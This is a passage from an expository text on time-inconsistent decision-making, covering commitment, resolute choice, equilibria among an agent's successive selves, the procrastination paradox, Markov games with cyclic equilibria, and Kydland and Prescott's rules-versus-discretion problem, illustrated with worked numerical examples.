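An agent that can restrict its later options has less need to predict its later choices. In the coupon example, the first self values the Depp film at 6.5 and the mediocre film at 3, so it would gain a lot by giving the coupon to a friend with instructions not to return it before the fourth Saturday. It would gain nothing by committing to a date for the report, because the sophisticated person already writes it on the first self's favourite Saturday. A naive person sees no need to commit in either case.

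Strotz opens his paper with Odysseus asking his crew to tie him up. His own examples include savings clubs with low returns, joining the army, and marrying in order to settle down. He chose to have his university salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking the money sooner. He thought people would bind themselves far more often if they were certain about their future tastes and opportunities. An agent that removes its later options loses the chance to respond to anything it didn't expect.

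Binding one's future self doesn't settle which self is right. Strotz asks what we should think of an irrevocable trust when the person who set it up tries to revoke it, and at which date that person's wishes should count. In practice, he suggests trusting people's judgment about their own future as long as it concerns dates at least a couple of years away, when no immediate pleasure is at stake.

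Gul and Pesendorfer offer an interpretation in which the selves don't disagree. Suppose a person buys an asset that she cannot sell for a year, because she would otherwise spend the money. Usually this is interpreted as her present self gaining at the expense of next year's self. But the chance to spend may instead be a temptation that is unpleasant to resist. At every date, she would then rank not having the chance first, having it and giving in second, and having it and resisting last. Both interpretations fit the same choices, but under the second, locking the money away is better for her at every date.

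### Keeping a plan because one has adopted it

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), the philosopher Edward McClennen defends resolute choice, a way of carrying out a plan without outside constraint. A resolute chooser adopts the plan that is best at the start, then follows it because she adopted it. In the coupon example, she resolves on the first Saturday to see the Depp film, and on the third she skips the great film even though nothing stops her from seeing it.

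The standard objection is that keeping the resolution is irrational when the time comes. On the third Saturday, the great film is worth 8 to her and waiting is worth 6.5. She keeps any benefit the resolution brought on the first two Saturdays even if she breaks the resolution now. Strotz had already said that it is "not rational" to follow a plan only because it was optimal at an earlier date. If she knows on the first Saturday that she will reason this way on the third, she cannot sincerely expect to carry out the plan, so she is back to the sophisticated solution.

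McClennen replies that the objection assumes what he calls separability, the principle that a person partway through a plan should choose as she would if the problem had started at that point. He rejects this principle because having made a plan can give her a reason to choose differently from someone who faces the same options without one. He also argues that resolute people do better. The resolute person sees the film worth 13 without paying for a device to bind herself, while the sophisticated person sees the one worth 3. Even the third self gains from being part of a resolute person, because it can look forward to something worth 6.5, whereas the sophisticated person has used the coupon by then.

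This is a good case for being resolute, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. The third self compares 6.5 with the 8 it could have today, not with what it would have had if she were sophisticated. McClennen can say that for someone who has truly resolved, the plan changes what she prefers on the third Saturday. But then her later objective no longer conflicts with her earlier one, which changes the example. If the plan doesn't change her preferences, letting it determine her later actions ends the regress, but she gives up the requirement that each of those actions be optimal by the objective she has when she takes it.

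Resoluteness also depends on whether the later self regards the plan as its own. In the grain example, generation 2 would also gain from belonging to a resolute line, because generation 1 would then leave it some grain. But generation 2 never adopted a plan, and once it has the grain, it prefers to eat it.

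## When there is no last moment

If a problem goes on forever, backward induction has no last self to start from. One remedy is to cut the problem off at some distant date T and solve it backwards from there, but the solution sometimes depends on the exact T.

Suppose a roof leaks. Repairing it costs 5 on the day of the repair, and each day of delay adds a cost of 2, which the owner incurs later. She discounts quasi-hyperbolically with β = 1/2 and δ = 1, so every cost after today counts half as much as a cost today. If she waits k days to repair it, today's self puts the total cost at ½ × (5 + 2k).

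| Day of the repair | Cost to today's self |
|---|---|
| Today | 5 |
| Tomorrow | 3.5 |
| In two days | 4.5 |
| In three days | 5.5 |

So a sophisticated self waits if a later self will repair the roof within two days, and repairs it now if the next repair is three or more days away.

Suppose that the repair is certain to happen on day T if it hasn't happened before. The selves on days T−1 and T−2 wait. The self on day T−3 would have to wait three days, so it repairs the roof, and by the same reasoning so do the selves on days T−6, T−9 and so on. If today is day 0 and T is 30, the owner repairs the roof today. If T is 31 she does it tomorrow, if T is 32 she does it in two days, and if T is 33 she again does it today. Today's answer depends on the remainder when T is divided by 3, so it does not converge as T grows.

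With no last date, there are three equilibria in which nobody randomises. The selves repair the roof, if it is still leaking, on days 0, 3, 6 and so on, or on days 1, 4, 7 and so on, or on days 2, 5, 8 and so on. The gap must be exactly three days. If it were shorter, a self on a repair day would rather wait for the next one, and if it were longer, the self on the day after a repair day wouldn't be willing to wait. Never repairing the roof isn't an equilibrium either, because the losses from delay would grow without limit and any self would do better to repair it.

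In another equilibrium, each self repairs the roof with probability 0.4. A self that waits then expects the repair 1/0.4 = 2.5 days later, at a cost of ½ × (5 + 5) = 5. Repairing now costs the same, so each self is willing to randomise. Other random patterns are also equilibria, such as one in which the selves alternate between repairing with probability 0.8 and not repairing at all.

Every day, a naive owner expects to repair the roof tomorrow, at a cost of 3.5, and she never does. With four Saturdays, a naive agent could learn to be sophisticated in at most two rounds, but the same process doesn't help her here. Once she sees that she never repairs the roof, every self wants to repair it immediately. Once she sees that, every self wants to wait for the next self to do it, and so on without end.

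Knowing that one has a self-control problem may not be enough to prevent endless delay. *Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2001) studies people who are only partially aware of theirs. Suppose the roof's owner believes her later selves will have a β of 0.6, when it will really be 0.5. She then predicts that a later self would put off the repair by one day, at a cost of 0.6 × 7 = 4.2, but not by two days, at a cost of 5.4. So she expects a repair on every second day. The next expected repair is never more than two days away, so she waits every day and the roof is never repaired.

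In their model, people can also choose from a menu of tasks, and an extra option can make someone procrastinate who otherwise wouldn't. Suppose the naive owner can only patch the roof, which costs 1 today and leaves 6 of damage to pay for later. Patching today costs her 1 + 3 = 4 and patching tomorrow costs ½ × (1 + 6 + 2) = 4.5, so she patches it today. If she can also choose the full repair, she compares the 4 with the 3.5 that a full repair would cost tomorrow, so she waits and ends up doing neither.

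### A different meaning of "optimal"

When there is a last date, we can work backwards from it, deriving each self's optimal action from those of later selves. If there is no last date, we can only check whether a complete pattern of behaviour is an equilibrium, and an action counts as "optimal" only as part of such a pattern. Repairing the roof today is optimal in the first cycle but not in the other two, and the owner's costs and preferences don't determine which cycle she is in.

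An equilibrium among selves need not maximise any objective that compromises between the selves' weights. Lattimore and Hutter give an example with only a few steps. An agent can take a reward of 4 now, or take 1 now and leave the next choice to its next self. A coin toss has already decided which of two situations it is in.

- In situation A, the next self can take 3 and stop, or take 1 followed by 3.
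- In situation B, the next self can take 1 and stop, or take 1 followed by 3.

The first self puts weights of 2, 1 and 2 on the three steps. The next self puts weights of 3 and 1 on the last two. In situation A, the next self would take 3 and stop, because it values that at 9 and the alternative at 6. Stopping there would be worth only 5 to the first self, so the first self takes the 4, which it values at 8. In situation B, the next self would take 1 and then 3, because it values that at 6 and the alternative at 3. That sequence would be worth 9 to the first self, so the first self gives up the 4.

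The sequences "4, 0, 0" and "1, 1, 3" are physically possible in both situations, but the agent ends up with the first in A and the second in B. An agent with a single set of weights would rank them the same way in both. The outcomes differ because of the reward of 3 that would tempt the next self but that the agent never collects.

### When an equilibrium exists

The roof has several equilibria, but other problems might have none. Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one subgame-perfect equilibrium exists, whatever discount weights each self uses, if two conditions hold. First, the agent has finitely many actions and possible observations, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Second, for each self, the most that any policy can earn from step t onwards, measured by that self's weights, shrinks to zero as t grows. The second condition always holds if each self's weights have a finite sum.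 Otherwise it restricts the environment, because the rewards available must shrink over time.

The proof cuts the problem off at later and later dates and solves each version by backward induction. As with the roof, the solutions may not converge. But there are only finitely many ways to behave on the first day, so infinitely many of the solutions must agree about it (for the roof, the solutions for T = 30, 33, 36 and so on agree about today). Infinitely many of those must also agree about the second day, and continuing like this produces a policy for the whole infinite future. If some self could gain by departing from that policy, it could also gain in a version cut off late enough, because everything after the cut-off is worth almost nothing to it. But the policy was an equilibrium in those versions, so no self can gain.

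The theorem does not cover the roof example, because the costs of delay are undiscounted after the first day and could add up without limit. The example's equilibria have to be checked directly, as above.

An equilibrium may also have to let the agent act differently on different dates, even when nothing else has changed. Huang and Zhou (2018), in *The Optimal Equilibrium for Time-Inconsistent Stopping Problems*, study agents who must decide when to stop a random process and collect a payoff. In one of their examples, the payoff for stopping starts at 1 and each day has an even chance of rising to 2, where it stays. A payoff tomorrow has a weight of 3/4, and the weights then fall very fast, for example to 0.1 for a payoff in two days and even less after that.

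Every self stops at 2. If later selves would also stop at 1, waiting is worth ¾ × 1.5 = 1.125, so today's self should wait. If later selves would wait at 1, waiting is worth less than 0.85, because most of its value comes from the chance of a rise tomorrow. So today's self should stop. Neither rule is a best response to itself, and Huang and Zhou conclude that there is no equilibrium.

This is consistent with Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, because their policies can depend on the past, and so on the date, whereas Huang and Zhou look for a rule that depends only on the current payoff. Suppose the selves stop at 1 on even days and wait on odd days. A self on an odd day gets 1.125 by waiting, while a self on an even day would get only 0.825 by waiting, so each does what is best for it. Similarly, "always repair" and "never repair" both fail for the roof, but a three-day cycle works.

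### Saving for later generations

Phelps and Pollak's generations can also follow many different patterns, even though one looks like the natural answer. Each generation consumes c of its wealth W and leaves the rest, which grows by a constant factor, to the next generation. Suppose satisfaction is the logarithm of consumption, and each generation weights the satisfaction of the generation t steps later by βδᵗ.

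If every later generation consumes the same fraction of its wealth, then all their consumption is proportional to W − c. The present generation therefore maximises

log c + β(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) log(W − c) + a constant

The sum in brackets is δ/(1 − δ), so the best choice is

c/W = (1 − δ)/(1 − δ + βδ)

The fraction that later generations consume affects only the constant, so the formula gives the best response whatever that fraction is. If all generations use it, they are in equilibrium. With β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, each consumes about 0.18 of its wealth, compared with 0.10 if β were 1.

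Backward induction gives the same result. With ten more generations to come, the first generation consumes about 0.25 of its wealth, and this share falls towards 0.18 as the number of generations grows. So assuming a distant last date doesn't distort the result here.

But all generations could gain by saving more. Each generation weights the generation after next at δ relative to the next one, but the next generation weights it at only βδ relative to itself. So each generation thinks its successors will consume too much, and would be willing to consume less if they did the same. If a generation could set one fraction for itself and all its successors, it would choose about 0.11. For that generation, this is as good as a 20% increase over equilibrium in its own consumption and that of every later generation. The later generations gain even more, because they also inherit more.

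A simple rule of consuming 0.11 isn't an equilibrium, since the best response to it is still 0.18. But the generations can support it with a threat. Each generation consumes 0.11 as long as all earlier ones have done so, and if any generation breaks the rule, every later generation consumes 0.18. A generation that breaks the rule gets at most what it would get if everyone consumed 0.18, which is worse than what it gets by keeping the rule. The threat is credible in the sense subgame perfection requires, because once a generation has broken the rule, 0.18 is every later generation's best response. The same threat can support any fraction between 0.11 and 0.18.

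These equilibria depend on memory, because two generations with the same wealth may act differently if their ancestors behaved differently. Requiring consumption to depend only on current wealth removes this dependence but doesn't guarantee a single answer. Krusell and Smith show this for a consumer with quasi-hyperbolic discounting who decides how much to save. With a finite horizon, the consumer's preferences and opportunities determine the answer, but with an infinite horizon there is a continuum of equilibria even under this requirement, so two identical people in identical situations may make different decisions.

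In these equilibria, the amount saved is a step function of wealth, so it stays the same over a range of wealth and then jumps. The jumps can make one self act more in the interest of another. If tomorrow's self will save much more once its wealth passes a threshold, today's self has a reason to save enough to bring it past that threshold. And because the selves' preferences conflict, a self may accept a jump in its own saving that would make no sense if their preferences agreed.

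This makes it difficult to predict saving from β and δ. One can add a requirement, for instance that the rule be the limit of finite-horizon solutions. This gives 0.18 in the logarithmic example, but the finite-horizon solutions have no limit in the roof example.

### When every self has the same objective

The selves can do badly even when they all have the same objective. Suppose that each day's self chooses "up" or "down", and they all get 1 if infinitely many of them choose up and 0 otherwise. They can easily get 1 by always choosing up. But never choosing up is also an equilibrium, in which they all get 0. If no other self ever chooses up, a self that does so still gets 0. Choosing down is therefore a best response for each self.

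The objective in this example lacks continuity at infinity. An objective has this property if any two histories that are identical for long enough have nearly the same value. Objectives that geometrically discount bounded rewards have it because distant rewards hardly affect the total. Under the "infinitely many ups" objective, a history with a million ups followed by only downs is worth 0, while one with ups forever is worth 1. These histories agree for a million days, and extending the agreement to a billion days would not bring their values any closer.

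Herings, Meshalkin and Predtetchinski (2019), in *Optimality, Equilibrium, and Curb Sets in Decision Problems Without Commitment*, show that a continuous objective is enough to solve the problem. They study selves who share one objective but can't commit to later actions. Each self has finitely many actions, and there are finitely many chance outcomes at each step. The objective may be any continuous function of the whole history, so it needn't be a discounted sum. They prove that a policy is a subgame-perfect equilibrium exactly when it is optimal after every history. This extends the contraction argument's result for discounted rewards.

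The harder half of the proof is showing that every equilibrium is optimal. Let σ be an equilibrium and η any other policy. Let σ_t be the policy that follows η for the first t steps and σ afterwards.

1. σ_t and σ_(t+1) differ only at one step, where σ_t uses the equilibrium action and σ_(t+1) uses the action from η. From the next step on, both follow σ.
2. Since σ is an equilibrium, the self at that step can't gain by using η's action instead. So σ_t is at least as good as σ_(t+1).
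3. By repeating this, we find that σ is at least as good as σ_t for every t.
4. As t grows, σ_t agrees with η for longer and longer. By continuity, its value approaches the value of η. So σ is at least as good as η.

Without continuity, the last step fails. If σ is "never up" and η is "always up", then each σ_t contains only finitely many ups and is worth 0, but η is worth 1.

The equilibrium has to be subgame-perfect. Herings and colleagues give an example with two steps, where at each step action a pays 1 and action b pays 0. Suppose the first self chooses b, and the second self would choose b after a but a after b. The total is 1, and the first self can't raise it by switching to a, because the second self would then choose b. This is a Nash equilibrium, even though choosing a twice would give both selves 2. It isn't subgame-perfect, because if the first self chose a, the second self would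 get more by also choosing a.

Even with continuity, there may be several optimal policies, but Herings and colleagues show that the selves can't end up with a bad combination by each following a different one. The selves may expect different, even incompatible, continuations, but as long as each expects later selves to act optimally, its best responses are exactly the actions that are optimal in its situation. This guarantee doesn't hold for the selves in the roof example, as we will see.

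### The procrastination paradox

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI safety, described a similar problem called the procrastination paradox. An agent wants someone to press a button at some time, and doesn't care when. Today's self reasons that tomorrow's self has the same goal and will make sure it is achieved, so there is no need to press the button today. Every later self reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. In Yudkowsky's version, the agent is a machine that acts on what it can prove about its successors, and the question is how far it can safely trust their reasoning.

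This goal also lacks continuity at infinity. A history in which the button is first pressed after a million days is worth 1, and one in which it is never pressed is worth 0. But unlike never choosing up, never pressing the button isn't an equilibrium. A self that correctly predicted that no later self would press it would press it now and raise the value from 0 to 1. The paradox therefore arises only if the selves have false beliefs. Each trusts the next one to act, although the next one is reasoning in the same way.

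A small penalty for delay would solve the problem, because if the agent discounts at all, pressing the button today is strictly better than leaving it to tomorrow. A small reward for delay makes the problem worse, because then there may be no equilibrium. This happens with the undiscounted agent whose reward grows while it waits. If some self would collect the reward, every earlier self should wait, since the reward will be larger by then. So at most one self can collect. But the self after that one would face a future in which no self ever collects, and it would collect the reward rather than get nothing. So there is no equilibrium, even if the selves can randomise. Lattimore and Hutter's second condition rules this case out, because what the agent can still earn never shrinks to zero.

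### Choosing among equilibria

When there are several equilibria, a natural first test is whether all the selves prefer one of them. Economists call one outcome a Pareto improvement on another if it is better for at least one person and worse for nobody, and they call an outcome Pareto optimal if no such improvement on it is possible. We can apply both terms to selves. By this test, consuming 0.11 of each generation's wealth is better than consuming 0.18.

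We can't expect an equilibrium to be Pareto optimal among all possible courses of action. In *Liberal parentalism*, Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis (2020) ask when a parent could make a child better off at every age by overriding the child's choices. They assume that the child correctly predicts how its preferences will change, and that there is a last date. They prove that for almost all preferences, the path the child follows by backward induction isn't Pareto optimal, as long as each choice could be slightly higher or lower. Preferences that never change are a rare exception.

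In one of their examples, a child has three days to finish a chore of size 3, and doing x of it in a day takes x² hours. The child discounts quasi-hyperbolically, with β = 1/2 and δ = 1, and counts past leisure in full. Working backwards, we get about 0.65 of the chore on the first day, 0.78 on the second and 1.57 on the third. The child's selves on all three days would prefer 0.7, 0.8 and 1.5. The first self would do a little more if it could rely on the second to do so too, but it can't. So even when there is only one equilibrium, the selves usually have reason to regret it.

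Another approach is to rule out equilibria that depend on threats the selves would rather not carry out. Suppose one generation breaks the rule of consuming 0.11. Every later generation is then supposed to consume 0.18, but they would all be better off if they forgave the lapse and went back to 0.11. If they would do that, the threat gives the first generation no reason to keep to the rule.

In 1996, Kocherlakota proposed a test based on this idea, which he called reconsideration-proofness. Roughly, an equilibrium passes if it is worth the same to every self after every history, and no other equilibrium with this property is worth more. The saving rule fails the test because a generation with a given amount of wealth is worse off if one of its ancestors broke the rule. Huang and Zhou note that such tests can greatly reduce the number of equilibria, but don't always leave only one value.

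The test can also favour an unattractive equilibrium. In the roof example, the selves in a cycle face costs of 5, 4.5 and 3.5 in turn, so none of the three cycles is worth the same to every self. The equilibrium in which each self repairs the roof with probability 0.4 treats them equally, but each then faces a cost of 5, as much as the worst-off self in a cycle.

### An equilibrium that every self prefers

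For some stopping problems, there is a much better answer. Huang and Zhou call an equilibrium optimal if it is worth at least as much as any other equilibrium in every state, and so to every self. They prove that exactly one such equilibrium exists if payoffs are bounded and never negative, some continuity conditions hold, and the discount function satisfies

δ(i) × δ(j) ≤ δ(i + j)

where δ(i) is the weight on a payoff i days away. Quasi-hyperbolic and hyperbolic discounting both satisfy this, because they make people more patient about delays that are further off.

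Suppose the payoff still starts at 1 and has an even chance each day of rising to 2, but tomorrow's weight is now just under 7/12 and later weights fall extremely slowly. If later selves would stop at 1, waiting is worth at most 7/12 × 1.5 = 0.875, so today's self stops too. If later selves would hold out for 2, waiting is worth almost 7/12 × 2, or about 1.17, so today's self also holds out. Stopping at 1 and holding out for 2 are therefore both equilibria. Holding out is the optimal equilibrium because it is better for any self that faces a payoff of 1 and makes no difference to one that faces 2.

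In general, the optimal equilibrium stops only in those states where every equilibrium would stop. More waiting helps because today's self is at least as patient about a future delay as the self who will face it. Suppose that a self i days from now would rather wait another j days for a larger payoff, even though waiting multiplies that payoff by δ(j). Relative to the smaller payoff, today's self multiplies the larger one by δ(i + j)/δ(i). Under the condition, this ratio is at least δ(j), so today's self also prefers that the later self wait.

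Huang and Zhou apply the theorem to a company that can make an investment with a revenue of 1. Each period, the cost of investing rises or falls by a factor of 1.3 with equal probability, and the company discounts hyperbolically. There are two equilibria. In one, the company invests once the cost falls to about 0.77, and in the other, it waits until the cost falls to about 0.59. Every self does at least as well in the second equilibrium.

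The argument doesn't work for the roof, where the selves are deciding when to pay a cost. A later self would put off the repair because it gives only half weight to the next day's costs. But today's self gives half weight to the costs on both days, so for it the delay only adds 2 to the cost. If the owner repaired the roof only on days when all three cycles include a repair, she would never repair it, because no day is a repair day in all three.

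The selves also disagree about which cycle is best. The table shows the loss from each cycle for the selves on the first three days, if the roof is still leaking when each self decides.

| | Repair on days 0, 3, 6, … | Repair on days 1, 4, 7, … | Repair on days 2, 5, 8, … |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self on day 0 | 5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Self on day 1 | 4.5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Self on day 2 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5 |

Each self prefers the cycle in which the next self does the repair, so no cycle is a Pareto improvement on another. A majority vote wouldn't select a cycle either, because two of the three selves prefer the second column to the third, two prefer the third to the first, and two prefer the first to the second.

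In Lattimore and Hutter's postponement example, the agent with a two-step horizon has exactly two equilibria, one in which its selves collect at odd steps and one in which they collect at even steps. Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first self should choose between them. Because it moves first, they argue, it can choose the equilibrium with even steps by waiting, and get 2/3 instead of 1/2.

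But at the second step, the next self is in the same position. If it also chooses its favourite equilibrium, it switches to odd steps and waits for 3/4. The self after that switches back, and the agent never collects anything, just like the naive agent with the same horizon. The roof's owner would never repair her roof for the same reason. Each self would rely on an equilibrium, but the next self would choose a different one. Letting the first self choose works only if later selves go along with its choice, and equilibrium alone gives them no reason to.

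Lattimore and Hutter call the problem of how selves might choose an equilibrium "surprisingly understudied". They see it as another reason to avoid the whole situation by giving agents time-consistent discount weights.

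## Several agents, each with its own objective

Time-consistent discount weights keep an agent's preferences from changing over time, but they don't determine what other agents will do. Suppose two routers share a network and each discounts its own rewards by 0.9 per step, so neither ever changes its ranking of worldlines. The first router's best link at noon still depends on which links the second will use in the afternoon, and the second router's best choices depend on what the first does after that. Defining the optimal action for either router therefore leads to a regress between the two objectives, even though each is time-consistent.

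### Markov games

The standard model for this situation is the Markov game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. *Markov (aka stochastic) games* (Farina, 2024) defines it as follows. The game has a finite set of states, and in each state s every player chooses an action. The list of everyone's choices, called the joint action a, determines a reward r_i(s, a) for each player i and the probability P(s′|s, a) that the next state will be s′. Each player maximises its own expected discounted sum of rewards.

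A stationary policy depends only on the current state. If the players follow stationary policies π, and π(a|s) is the probability of joint action a in state s, then the values to player i satisfy

V_i(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) Q_i(s, a)

Q_i(s, a) = r_i(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s, a) V_i(s′)

The policies are an equilibrium if, in every state s, they form a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game in which joint action a gives each player i a payoff of Q_i(s, a). These payoffs include the value of everything that happens later, which depends on the same policies.

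In 1964, Fink and Takahashi proved in separate papers that every discounted game of this kind has at least one stationary equilibrium if the numbers of states, actions and players are finite. The proof Farina gives starts with a rule for revising policies, which shifts probability towards actions that do better than the policy's average. A small change in the policies changes the result only slightly, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem the rule leaves some set of policies, one for each player, unchanged. In that set, no action does better than its policy's average. With the others' policies fixed, each player faces an ordinary single-agent problem, in which a policy is optimal if no one-step change improves it, by the contraction argument. Each player's policy is therefore optimal given the others'.

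The theorem guarantees that a solution exists, but not that it is unique or that repeated revision will find it. The contraction argument required the best value to change no more than the guesses do, but the value of a Nash equilibrium can change by much more.

*Value-Set Iteration* (Gan and Majumdar, 2025) describes a game that shows this. At each step, two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and the game continues only if both cooperate. Each player has a discount factor of 2/3. The table gives one player's immediate reward.

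| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −1 |
| Defect | 2 | 0 |

Let v be a guess at what continuing is worth to each player. If both cooperate, each gets 1 + 2v/3. A player who defects while the other cooperates gets 2, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of the one-shot game only if v is at least 1.5. Suppose we revise the guess by assuming that the players cooperate whenever mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. A guess of 1.5 becomes 2, then 2.33, and approaches 3. A guess of 1.49 makes cooperating worth slightly less than 2, so both players defect and the guess becomes 0, where it stays. One revision turns a gap of 0.01 between guesses into a gap of 2, so the revision is not a contraction. The solution is also not unique, since always cooperating, worth 3, and always defecting, worth 0, are both equilibria.

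Gan and Majumdar use this game to warn against cutting off an infinite problem at a distant step. If there is a last step, both players defect there. Knowing this, they also defect at the step before, and so on back to the start. Each player gets 0 no matter how distant the last step is, while in the infinite game each can get 3. For a single agent with the same discount factor, ignoring everything after the fiftieth step would make almost no difference.

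Repeated revision still works in some games. If all players have the same rewards, we can take the maximum over joint actions, as for a single agent. Shapley showed that revision is also a contraction when two players have exactly opposed rewards. In that case, if a player's opponent is nearly indifferent between two actions, so is the player. When the players' rewards are neither identical nor exactly opposed, a nearly indifferent opponent's choice may still make a large difference to the player.

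### A game with a cyclic solution

*Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, 2005) constructs a very small game in which this causes trouble. The game has two states, and only one player has a choice in each. Both players use the discount factor γ = 3/4.

| State | Choice | Reward to player 1 | Reward to player 2 | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 keeps | 1 | 0 | 1 |
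| 1 | Player 1 sends | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | Player 2 keeps | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Player 2 sends | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If player 1 always sends, player 2 should send too, so that player 1 can send again and give player 2 another 3. But if player 2 always sends, player 1 should keep. If player 1 always keeps, player 2 should keep, and if player 2 always keeps, player 1 should send. So no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. In the only stationary equilibrium, player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12. The randomness is surprising because the players never move at the same time and can see everything, so neither gains from being unpredictable in the way a poker player does.

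In this equilibrium, keeping and sending are each worth 4 to the player who chooses. A single agent facing such a tie could take either action, but here each player must randomise with the exact probability that makes the other player indifferent.

The values Q_i(s, a) are therefore not enough to determine the policy. Suppose player 1 gets an extra 0.25 whenever it sends and whenever player 2 keeps. All the values Q_i(s, a) at equilibrium stay the same, but player 2 now has to send with probability 1/2 instead of 5/12. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that for every game of this type there is another with the same state-action values and a different equilibrium. This is a problem for the many learning algorithms that estimate state-action values and then derive a policy from them. Storing the state values as well might solve it, since in this example the value of state 2 to player 1 is 5.33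 in the original game and 5 in the modified one.

Zinkevich and colleagues propose looking for a different kind of equilibrium. If we start with values of zero in the original game and repeatedly revise them, letting each player take the action that looks better, the values never settle on those of the stationary equilibrium. Instead, the choices start repeating every five rounds. Each round of revision moves one day further back from the end, so we have to reverse the rounds to put the choices in calendar order.

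| Day of the cycle | Player 1, if in state 1 | Player 2, if in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keeps | Keeps |
| 2 | Keeps | Keeps |
| 3 | Keeps | Sends |
| 4 | Sends | Sends |
| 5 | Sends | Keeps |

After day 5 the cycle starts again, and neither player can gain by departing from it on any day. Player 2 sends on day 3 because player 1 will send on day 4, which gives player 2 a reward of 3. Player 1 sends on day 5 because player 2 will then keep for two days, which gives player 1 a reward of 3 each day. Neither player randomises. Player 1's choice is always worth at least 5.19 and player 2's at least 4.27, compared with 4 for each in the stationary equilibrium.

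As with the leaking roof, what is optimal today depends on the date, even though the rewards don't. The cycle has the same weakness, because starting it a day later gives another equilibrium and the players have to agree on which day it is. But they don't need to remember what anyone has done, though they would if cooperation depended on threats.

Zinkevich and colleagues prove that their method finds a cyclic equilibrium in every game of this type. When they tested it on thousands of random turn-taking games, the values settled into a cycle of at most 100 steps in 99.99% of them. In 26% of their largest games with simultaneous moves, none of the usual methods found a stationary equilibrium. One method found a cyclic equilibrium in about 99% of the random games. These were correlated equilibria, in which a referee privately recommends an action to each player and nobody can gain by disobeying.

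### Keeping a set of values

Gan and Majumdar also look for correlated equilibria, but they want the best one by the referee's own objective. Achieving it usually requires policies that depend on the history of play, for example because the players will cooperate only if defection has consequences later. A list of what to do after every possible history would be too long to store, so their algorithm stores a set of values for each state instead. The set contains every combination of values that the players could get from some equilibrium starting there.

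The algorithm starts with sets of values that are too large and repeatedly removes values that no equilibrium could support. In the cooperation game, suppose we first guess that each player can get at most 6 from continuing. Cooperating today is then worth at most 1 + (2/3) × 6 = 5. Using 5 as the new limit gives 4.33, and the limit keeps falling towards 3, the value of permanent cooperation. The value of 0 from defecting also stays in the set, so starting from too high a guess finds both equilibria, whereas starting from 0 would miss cooperation.

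The proof uses monotonicity, since there is no contraction here. If the sets of future values grow, the set of present values grows or stays the same. Tarski's fixed-point theorem then guarantees a largest collection of sets that the revision leaves unchanged, and Gan and Majumdar prove that this is exactly the collection of equilibrium values.

In practice, the algorithm stops after finitely many rounds. It finds a policy whose value is within ε of the best equilibrium's, but players may be able to gain up to δ by deviating from it. The running time grows as a power of 1/(εδ(1 − γ)), and the exponent increases with the number of players. Gan and Majumdar prove that if no gain from deviating is tolerated, even guaranteeing a fixed fraction of the best value is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that always works.

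### When the best promise is not the best later act

The players in the games so far want different things, but Kydland and Prescott's government has the same fixed objective as everyone else. Stokey (2003), in *“Rules vs. Discretion” After Twenty-Five Years*, remarks that people have always complained about greedy rulers, but that a problem in a society of identical households is more surprising.

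Kydland and Prescott explain the problem with two periods. Let g₁ and g₂ be the government's policies, and let x₁ and x₂ be people's decisions. The social objective is S(x₁, x₂, g₁, g₂). People look ahead, so what they do in the first period depends on the policy they expect in the second:

x₁ = X₁(g₁, g₂)

x₂ = X₂(x₁, g₁, g₂)

When the second period arrives, x₁ is already fixed. The government therefore chooses g₂ so that a small change in it would bring no further gain, either directly or through x₂:

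∂S/∂g₂ + ∂S/∂x₂ × ∂X₂/∂g₂ = 0

A government that could choose g₂ in advance would also consider how the choice affects x₁. Its condition has an extra term:

∂S/∂g₂ + ∂S/∂x₂ × ∂X₂/∂g₂ + ∂X₁/∂g₂ × [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ × ∂X₂/∂x₁] = 0

The extra term is the effect of the expected policy on people's first decision, multiplied by the total effect of that decision on the objective. Unless this term is zero, the best policy to promise differs from the best policy to carry out. If people know this, they won't believe the promise.

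Kydland and Prescott illustrate this with a flood plain. Suppose a house there is worth 3 more to each household than a house elsewhere. If all the households build there, floods will cost each of them 8 unless the government builds levees, which cost each household 5 in taxes. The total effect on each household is as follows.

| | Levees | No levees |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone builds on the plain | 3 − 5 = −2 | 3 − 8 = −5 |
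| Nobody builds on the plain | Not needed | 0 |

The best outcome is for nobody to build there, and the government could achieve it by convincing people that it will never build levees. But once the houses exist, levees reduce the loss from 5 to 2, so a government that cares about the households will build them. A household that expects its neighbours to build on the plain knows this. Its own choice won't affect whether there are levees or how much tax it pays, so it gains 3 by joining them, and everyone ends up at −2. (If it expected to be alone there, it would stay away, because nobody would build a levee for one house.)

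The promise not to build levees has the same defect as the firm's threat of a price war in the entry example. Subgame perfection rules out both, but ruling out the promise leaves everyone worse off, including the government.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) traces the inconsistency to the government's constraints, whereas in Strotz's problem it comes from changing preferences. Before people act, the government must consider how they will respond to its policy, but afterwards it takes their actions as given. Taxes on savings are another example. High taxes discourage people from saving, but taxing what they have already saved does not. A government that needs a lot of revenue will therefore take all the savings, so people who foresee this save nothing.

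Governments may not notice the problem. Kydland and Prescott consider officials who estimate how people behave, choose the best policy given that behaviour, and repeat the process after people have adapted. In most of their examples, the officials end up with the consistent policy, which is worse than the best policy they could have promised. In some, the process never settles, and attempts to stabilise the economy make it less stable.

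### Rules, reputation and delegation

Kydland and Prescott's best-known application is inflation. Suppose unemployment is normally 5% and the government would like it to be 3%. Inflation lowers unemployment only if it is higher than people expected when they agreed their wages:

unemployment = 5 − ½ × (inflation − expected inflation)

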